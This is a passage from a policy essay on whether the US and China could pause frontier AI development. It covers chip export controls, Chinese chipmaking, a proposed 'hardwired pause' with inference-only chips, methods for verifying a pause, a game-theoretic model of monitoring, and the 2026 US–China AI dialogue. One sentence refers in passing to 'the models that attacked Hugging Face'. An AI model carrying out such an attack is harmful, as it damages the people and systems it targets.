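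The legal basis is uncertain as well. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out compute, and that it had supported a bill to give it the power it now claims. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule had prohibited this kind of rental all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that claim with open disbelief, since companies had built data centres across Southeast Asia on the understanding that such rental was allowed.

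American policy has also moved in both directions within a year. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. Even then Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. A president planning a pause of a year or two could not assume that the controls protecting it would last that long.

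### How much time the controls could buy

A rough calculation suggests that the immediate effect on China's position would be small. On the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of compute adds about 3.25 months of lead. If China lost all its remote access, which is nearly a quarter of its compute, the American lead would grow by about 1.3 months. If it somehow lost every smuggled chip as well, the lead would grow by a little under three months. In Gan's model of a halted leader, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter had a similar effect, delaying it by a month and a half.

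The controls would matter more over time, because they also deny China the chips that it would have rented or smuggled in later years. Some Chinese companies are already short of compute. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, and Alibaba's chief executive expects its shortage to worsen over the next two years. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have less to fall back on. These three make no profit, and they need to keep releasing new models to attract investors.

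In the earlier test, the substitutes in the historical cases raised the offset, s. Chip controls instead reduce L, because they limit what the rival can do in the first place. They would help most against a Chinese attempt to catch up at the frontier, and much less against hacking with models that China already has, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

An American pause could weaken export controls on AI chips. Nvidia currently sells the chips that don't go to China to other buyers, usually American companies. If a pause reduced American demand for training chips, Nvidia and its suppliers would have unsold stock and a stronger reason to lobby for exports to China.

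### China's own chips

China's factories still cannot replace the chips that export controls block. SMIC, the state-backed manufacturer that Huawei relies on, has limited capacity, is expanding slowly and cannot make the most advanced chips, largely because it has trouble getting chipmaking tools. 80,000 Hours estimates that America produces about 50 times as much AI compute as China.

Memory is an even tighter limit. CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

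The trend is in China's favour, though. Huawei took a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But their share could rise without any increase in output if imports fall. For example, if China makes 40 chips and imports 60, its own share is 40%. If imports then fall to five, that share rises to 89%, but China gets only 45 chips instead of 100.

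Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that strict export controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. They probably have, since Huawei gains customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But Beijing wants a domestic chip industry whether or not American chips are for sale. After Washington approved sales of the H200, Chinese officials in effect blocked imports to make companies buy Chinese chips. Looser controls would give Chinese companies more compute now, and there is little sign that they would make Beijing stop pursuing self-sufficiency.

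### The hardwired pause

The concentration of the chip industry could also support a pause that both countries wanted. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a conventional version. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track production so that new chips went only there. They would also restrict research that made it possible to train powerful models with less compute or on scattered chips.

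In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would register the existing chips, check that nobody was using them for training, and retire them as the new chips arrived. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that such a pause might last about ten years.

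The idea of an inference-only chip works because training, unlike inference, requires a chip to calculate how each weight should change and store the new value. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for this. In the strictest version, the weights of an approved model are part of the circuit, so nobody can replace them with another model's.

The Toronto company Taalas already has a small chip, the HC1, that permanently stores one of Meta's models in silicon, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Taalas says the chip produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, though no independent test has confirmed this. The HC1 needs no high-bandwidth memory, so tighter government restrictions on that memory would not stop production of such chips.

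The HC1 is a long way from a frontier chip, because its model has only eight billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips working together. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory, partly for small sets of extra weights that adapt the model to a task. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a chip with fixed weights doesn't have to fetch them, but it still has to move the intermediate results the model produces as it works. A useful inference chip will therefore need some rewritable memory, and its designers would have to ensure that nobody could use it for large-scale training.

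Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause is feasible mainly because of the amount of computing it would restrict. One computer training a small model might escape notice, but going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating would have to convince the world that all those chips were doing something else. Fithian adds that the chips are easy to trace, because businesses record such expensive purchases and declare them to the tax authorities.

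The argument about scale is convincing. The argument about tax records is less so, because it works for an American company that wants a deduction but not for smugglers or a government that hides purchases from its own public accounts. If smuggled chips make up a fifth of China's supply, a large part of the stock is already missing from the records. The Mint article accepts that a pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. Methods for checking how registered chips are being used are also still in development.

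### Why ten years may be too long

More efficient training would gradually undermine a hardwired pause. As an illustration, suppose a frontier model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. Someone breaking the pause could train an equally good model with about 3,100 chips after five years, and about 100 after ten. If the number halved only every two years, 3,100 chips would be enough after ten. A pause would probably slow research into efficiency, because researchers test new methods by training models. But the authors themselves say the length of the pause depends on how fast efficiency improves, and governments would find it much harder to suppress new training methods than to count chips.

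Retiring the old chips would leave fewer for anyone to misuse. It would also make the pause harder to reverse, since a country that wanted to train again would first have to restart chip production. But the United States and its allies have better factories than China and could restart faster, so Chinese leaders might think that only their rival could end the pause quickly.

A ban on training also doesn't remove dangerous models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments would then need to focus on inference. Chips that run only approved models offer some protection if the approval process is strict. But the models that attacked Hugging Face had already finished much of their training, and faster chips would let such models run more cheaply and in greater numbers.

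Companies whose models won approval would also face no new competitors for years. Eichengreen and his co-authors recognise that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. China has a further reason for concern, because a freeze in 2027 would keep its best models behind American ones for a decade.

The proposal assumes both countries want to pause, provided each can verify what the other is doing. Holliday suggests that the United States could also pause alone for a time, which might interest China in joining. Fithian thinks that if China refused, it could at least be slowed a lot, though imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

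If the United States unilaterally stopped producing training chips, China would also lose much of its future supply, because it depends heavily on American chips. A halt to training alone would not have this effect. But by stopping production, the United States would also give up its fastest way to resume if China broke through with its own chips.

### Beijing's charge of containment

Chinese officials and commentators quickly connected calls for a slowdown with export controls. They had some grounds, because Amodei's essay in September called for both. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running." Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition"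 and called for open and inclusive development.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made a related complaint in a journal article published the weekend Amodei's essay appeared. According to The Insider, citing The Washington Post, he wrote that some countries use national security as a pretext for denying others advanced technology. Chen had probably finished the article before he could have read the essay. If so, it shows that Beijing already saw American AI policy as containment, and the call for a slowdown fitted that view.

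OpenAI briefly paused some of its training a month before Ma spoke, so he is wrong that no company will slow down. The broader complaint is stronger, because Amodei wants democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allows, and tighter chip controls would increase that lead. From Beijing's perspective, China would have to stay behind so that the United States could be careful without losing its lead.

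Guo responded similarly to the November rule. According to VOA, he accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of violating understandings between the two countries, and said China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests.

### Trading the controls for a Chinese pause

Denying chips to China probably makes China less likely to respond to an American pause with its own restraint. A pause that began alongside new export controls would look more like an attempt to preserve a lead than the clear, peaceful signal that Schelling and Osgood had in mind. It would also do little to reassure China in Kydd's terms, because the controls would reduce the risk the United States took by pausing.

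But Washington could also offer to relax specific export controls in return for a Chinese pause that it could verify. This would be a form of conditional reciprocity, the strategy that worked best in Bunn and Holloway's Cold War cases. Inference-only chips would suit such an offer, because China could use them in its economy without gaining the means to train a frontier model. They would still let China run more copies of any model the two governments had approved, and it could use those copies for hacking if the approval process had missed that ability.

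The American record on this kind of bargaining is discouraging, since the plan for a new nuclear cruise missile has not persuaded Russia to cut its tactical weapons. China's refusal of the H200 also suggests that Beijing may value access to American chips less than Americans assume. An offer of access would probably appeal to China most in 2027, when the new controls are likely to hurt Chinese companies badly. It would probably appeal much less if Chinese factories are supplying most of the country's needs by 2028.

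## Verifying a pause, and how long it stays enforceable

Washington could trade chips for a Chinese pause only if it could check that China had stopped. Verification could also help a government that pauses alone by turning one-sided restraint into mutual restraint, because a rival willing to match the pause will want evidence that it is real. It can also give warning of a secret advance, in which a country continues forbidden development while appearing to comply. The earlier the warning comes, the less harm (L in the earlier test) the restrained side suffers before it responds.

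Gan's simulations suggest that a 12-month pause by both countries would lower the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, hardly better than the 29% from a one-sided pause of the same length. But if the leader pauses alone for longer than that, the follower overtakes it. Two countries that pause together can pause for longer, which lowers the risk to 7% at 24 months and 2.3% at 36. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger for both. If both continue until they finish, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% risk.

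### What inspectors could check

Inspectors in nuclear arms control measure physical things. Under the 1987 treaty, for example, they identified banned Soviet missiles with a sensor that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, describe this sensor in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) and say that nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting".

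Both points are right about AI models, which are files that people can copy. They matter less for a pause, because inspectors would need to know whether large numbers of chips were training a model, not how dangerous the model was. Chips are physical, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute can be detected, withheld and measured, unlike data and algorithms.

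| What inspectors would check | State of the method in late 2026 | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Makers and buyers keep records, but there is no international register | Chips already missing from the records, and what any chip is doing |
| Declared data centres | Satellites can watch large sites, but no treaty makes governments declare them | Undeclared sites, especially small ones |
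| Power use | Meters are ordinary equipment, but governments have no agreed way to use them for this | Whether a busy site is training models or running them |
| Training records | Mostly research and designs on paper | Work that never enters the records |
| Visits by inspectors | Routine in arms control, untried between AI rivals | Places the inspectors don't know about |
| Reports from staff | Possible now, but dangerous where the state runs the secret programme | Whatever staff do not know or dare not report |

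Counting chips is the most promising place to start, because so few factories make them. Inspectors who knew how many chips the factories had produced, and where each one went, could treat a missing batch as a warning without finding the building it was in. This would also work if a developer split a training run among several sites. Chips might eventually confirm their rough location electronically, if their security features were good enough. But the count would be incomplete from the start, because some chips have already been smuggled.

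A chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing. Power use helps only a little, since a data centre that answers questions for millions of users runs day and night, just as one training a model does. To tell training from this kind of work, called inference, inspectors would need records of the calculations themselves. The operator could log what the chips calculated, and inspectors could repeat a random sample to see whether the results matched. Repeating a calculation can give slightly different results even when the operator is honest, so engineers would have to decide how large a difference should count as suspicious.

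The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls verification "indispensable" to any agreed slowdown. It warns that totals, such as the amount of computing that went into a model or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to expose a government determined to hide its work. More detailed checks are at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives a first outline of a system for governments that don't trust each other, and invites readers to look for flaws in the design before anyone tests a version in the lab.

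Inspectors also face an unequal burden of proof. Finding one hidden training site proves that a country has cheated, but no number of clean inspections can prove that no such site exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford survey, lists this among the main difficulties, along with the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. That conflict arises for AI because inspectors could copy the training methods they check.

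Staff can reveal what machines and satellites miss. Frontier training needs many skilled engineers, so a secret project would have many potential informants. But Biopreparat also had thousands of staff, and it had run for 15 years before Pasechnik defected, whereas an AI pause would need far quicker warning.

### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Gan uses a simple game to work out how quickly a warning must come. Two governments each choose whether to pause or advance, and they receive these payoffs before paying for monitoring.

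| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A country that pauses gets** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **A country that advances gets** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan calculates the payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that advances while the other pauses can expect 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

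Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and each gets 1.0. Monitoring can change that if it exposes a secret advance within the response window, while the other country can still respond before the advance decides the contest. The other country then restarts its own programme, and both fall back to 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because a country that kept waiting would get only 0.6.

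Let m be the monitoring rate, meaning the average number of findings a month while a secret programme is running, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that the programme escapes discovery in that time is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, deterring a secret advance requires about 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32% chance of discovering it in time. That chance is enough because a cheater loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if successful.

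The required chance of detection looks achievable with imperfect methods. If four independent methods each had a one-in-ten chance of exposing a secret programme within the year, together they would have about a 34% chance of exposing it. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a government that hid a site from satellites would probably also watch its staff closely.

Deterrence also gives limited protection against a government that cheats anyway, which has a 68% chance of success at the minimum monitoring rate. To cut that to 10%, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring, more than either would accept in this example. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each unit of m, and each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither would accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. That rate gives just under an even chance of catching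 a cheat within 12 months.

Adequate monitoring doesn't guarantee that both countries will pause, because both still race if each expects the other to cheat. The cost of 27 covers only resources, not the military or commercial secrets that inspectors might learn.

### Why the agreement weakens

In the follower model described earlier, China needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan uses this catch-up time as the response window for a secret Chinese advance. He assumes that both countries keep doubling their compute every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster.

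| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The break-even point comes at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Neither country has cheated by then, and the gap between their best models is the same as on the first day, so an intelligence service that watched only that gap would miss the change.

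Cheaper monitoring makes a large difference. If it costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 31.8. After that the game no longer applies, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

The countries could also agree to do the same safety research during the pause and let inspectors check that they did. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk remaining after a 36-month mutual pause by 32%. In the game, the same cut lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each country will give up more to prevent it, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. This would be an attractive term to negotiate because both governments would want some of the research anyway.

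A slow response shortens the agreement. If the United States needed one month to restart after a finding, cooperation would last until month 14.8, but if it needed two, only until month 10.9. AI companies can probably restart much faster than the United States resumed atmospheric nuclear tests after 1961, as OpenAI's short pauses suggest, but only if they keep their chips and staff ready.

The agreement is also harder to sustain between equals. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At the assumed monitoring cost, an agreement with such a follower could never start. This is a reason not to wait for China to catch up before negotiating, although China might be more willing to negotiate then.

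### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says he has no evidence to guide his values for survival and control, and he also chose the monitoring cost. He assumes a fixed 12-month window for answering a secret American advance. If growing American compute shortens that window too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

Changing the assumed danger of a race affects the result more. The game uses milder risks than Gan's simulations. With the simulated risks, a race at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

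Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. That may be too strong, since in his simulation of a 36-month pause the leader is overtaken and still finishes first. A temporary lead would decide the contest only if the follower could use it to do something decisive, such as attack the leader's computer networks.

The least realistic assumption may be that every finding is true and public. Evidence about a secret AI project could be as unclear as the public evidence for the alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020. One government might consider it too weak to act on, but another that already wanted to resume development might consider it enough, so a false alarm could end a pause that nobody had broken.

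The shrinking window itself does not depend on these chosen values. It follows from the growth of compute while both countries' models stand still.

### What a cap on chips would change

If both countries stopped adding chips, a secret programme that started in the second year would be no faster than one that started on the first day. The response window would stay at 12 months or slightly longer, and the same modest amount of monitoring would still be enough. Replacing training chips with inference-only chips could lengthen the window further, because it would reduce the supply of training compute. But if compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9.

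A cap on chips would have to cover China's own factories, and more efficient training methods could still speed up a secret programme. A cap would also make each hidden chip more valuable, because it would be a larger share of the world total. For example, 100,000 secret chips are 1% of a total of 10 million, but 10% of a total of one million.

Counting chips would also slow a cheating country's secret research, a benefit that the game leaves out. Gan assumes that the country secretly runs its entire normal programme, which it could hardly do if inspectors were watching most of its chips. If it had only a tenth of its usual research compute, its own research would run at about a third of its usual speed, because research speed in his model rises with the square root of compute. In the simpler version of the follower model, the catch-up time would then rise from 12 months to nearly 20. This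 would give inspectors more time to find the secret programme, though its smaller size would make it harder to find.

### The five-year pause in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that supplied Gan's 12-month figure, has written the most detailed proposal for a verified pause. *AI 2040* calls the proposal "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without action by the American and Chinese governments. The two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race and let AI advance under joint supervision. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart it in 2040.

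During the pause, each country would declare its compute and let inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in audited clusters, and research would be open. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the inspectors would track 98.5% of chips, using technology that would take one to two years to develop.

If the world had 20 million chips, the 1.5% missing from the system would come to 300,000, roughly three times as many as GPT-6 Astra's training probably needed. But a secret programme would have to gather them in one country, and if the pause collapsed, it would be competing with a far larger legal stock.

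Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan's focus on specialised chips. An Nvidia H100 costs about $40,000, so no phone or laptop contains one, and combining hundreds of weaker chips is very inefficient. This is a good answer to fears that governments would have to license home computers, but it is less reassuring about large buyers, such as the Chinese companies that have been buying gaming and design cards in bulk.

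Plan A would last far longer than the agreements in Gan's game. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* notes that it would let many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. This aim could make the agreement fairer and more attractive to China, but it would also make the agreement harder to enforce because the rivals would be more alike.

In Gan's version of the game for two equal countries, a secret advance becomes decisive once it opens a lead equal to 12 months of progress at the full speed possible at the start. The time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start to 3.9 months after two years. If compute kept doubling every six months, the same formula would give a window of about one month after four years. Deterrence would then need more than 11 times as much monitoring as at the start, and both countries would pay for it only if monitoring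 cost less than a sixth of what Gan assumes. A one-month delay in restarting would use up nearly the whole window.

Plan A might avoid this. Eight doublings in four years would multiply the world's compute by 256, and shortages of electricity and factories could prevent that much growth. The plan also puts each side's newest computers where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed, so a government could respond to cheating by disabling machines instead of restarting a race. Gan's game doesn't include that option. But disabling the machines could start a war, especially if the finding of cheating turned out to be wrong.

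According to the summary, Plan A relies on about ten years passing before untrackable compute becomes feasible. If that period begins with the agreement in 2029, it ends in 2039, a year before development is due to resume. The plan therefore has no margin if untrackable compute becomes feasible sooner.

People who replied to the announcement focused on this weakness. One critic argued that open research would help somebody find an algorithm efficient enough to run powerful AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted legal limits on what researchers may share. One of the plan's authors answered that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant suggested restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve, and guessed this might gain 15 to 30 years. In Gan's model, this approach would slow the loss of response time more directly than a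 plan that lets compute grow.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter about research. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training and ban research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would protect the response window if it worked, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what a small group of mathematicians is working on.

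### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

The two governments have not begun to negotiate anything like these proposals, but in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's name for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI dialogue.

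Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

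Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times). Trump said afterwards that safety measures "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, iDNES.cz, in Czech).

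The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

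TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. This promise would be much harder to check than a pause in training, because satellites and chip counts can reveal a large data centre but not whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

There is no public sign that the dialogue held a separate session in November, or that either government has offered to declare its compute or admit inspectors. Bessent still says that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. During a pause, a government that detected suspicious activity could still use the incident channel to ask about it before restarting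 its own programme. This would help only if someone on the other side answered and could offer evidence. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
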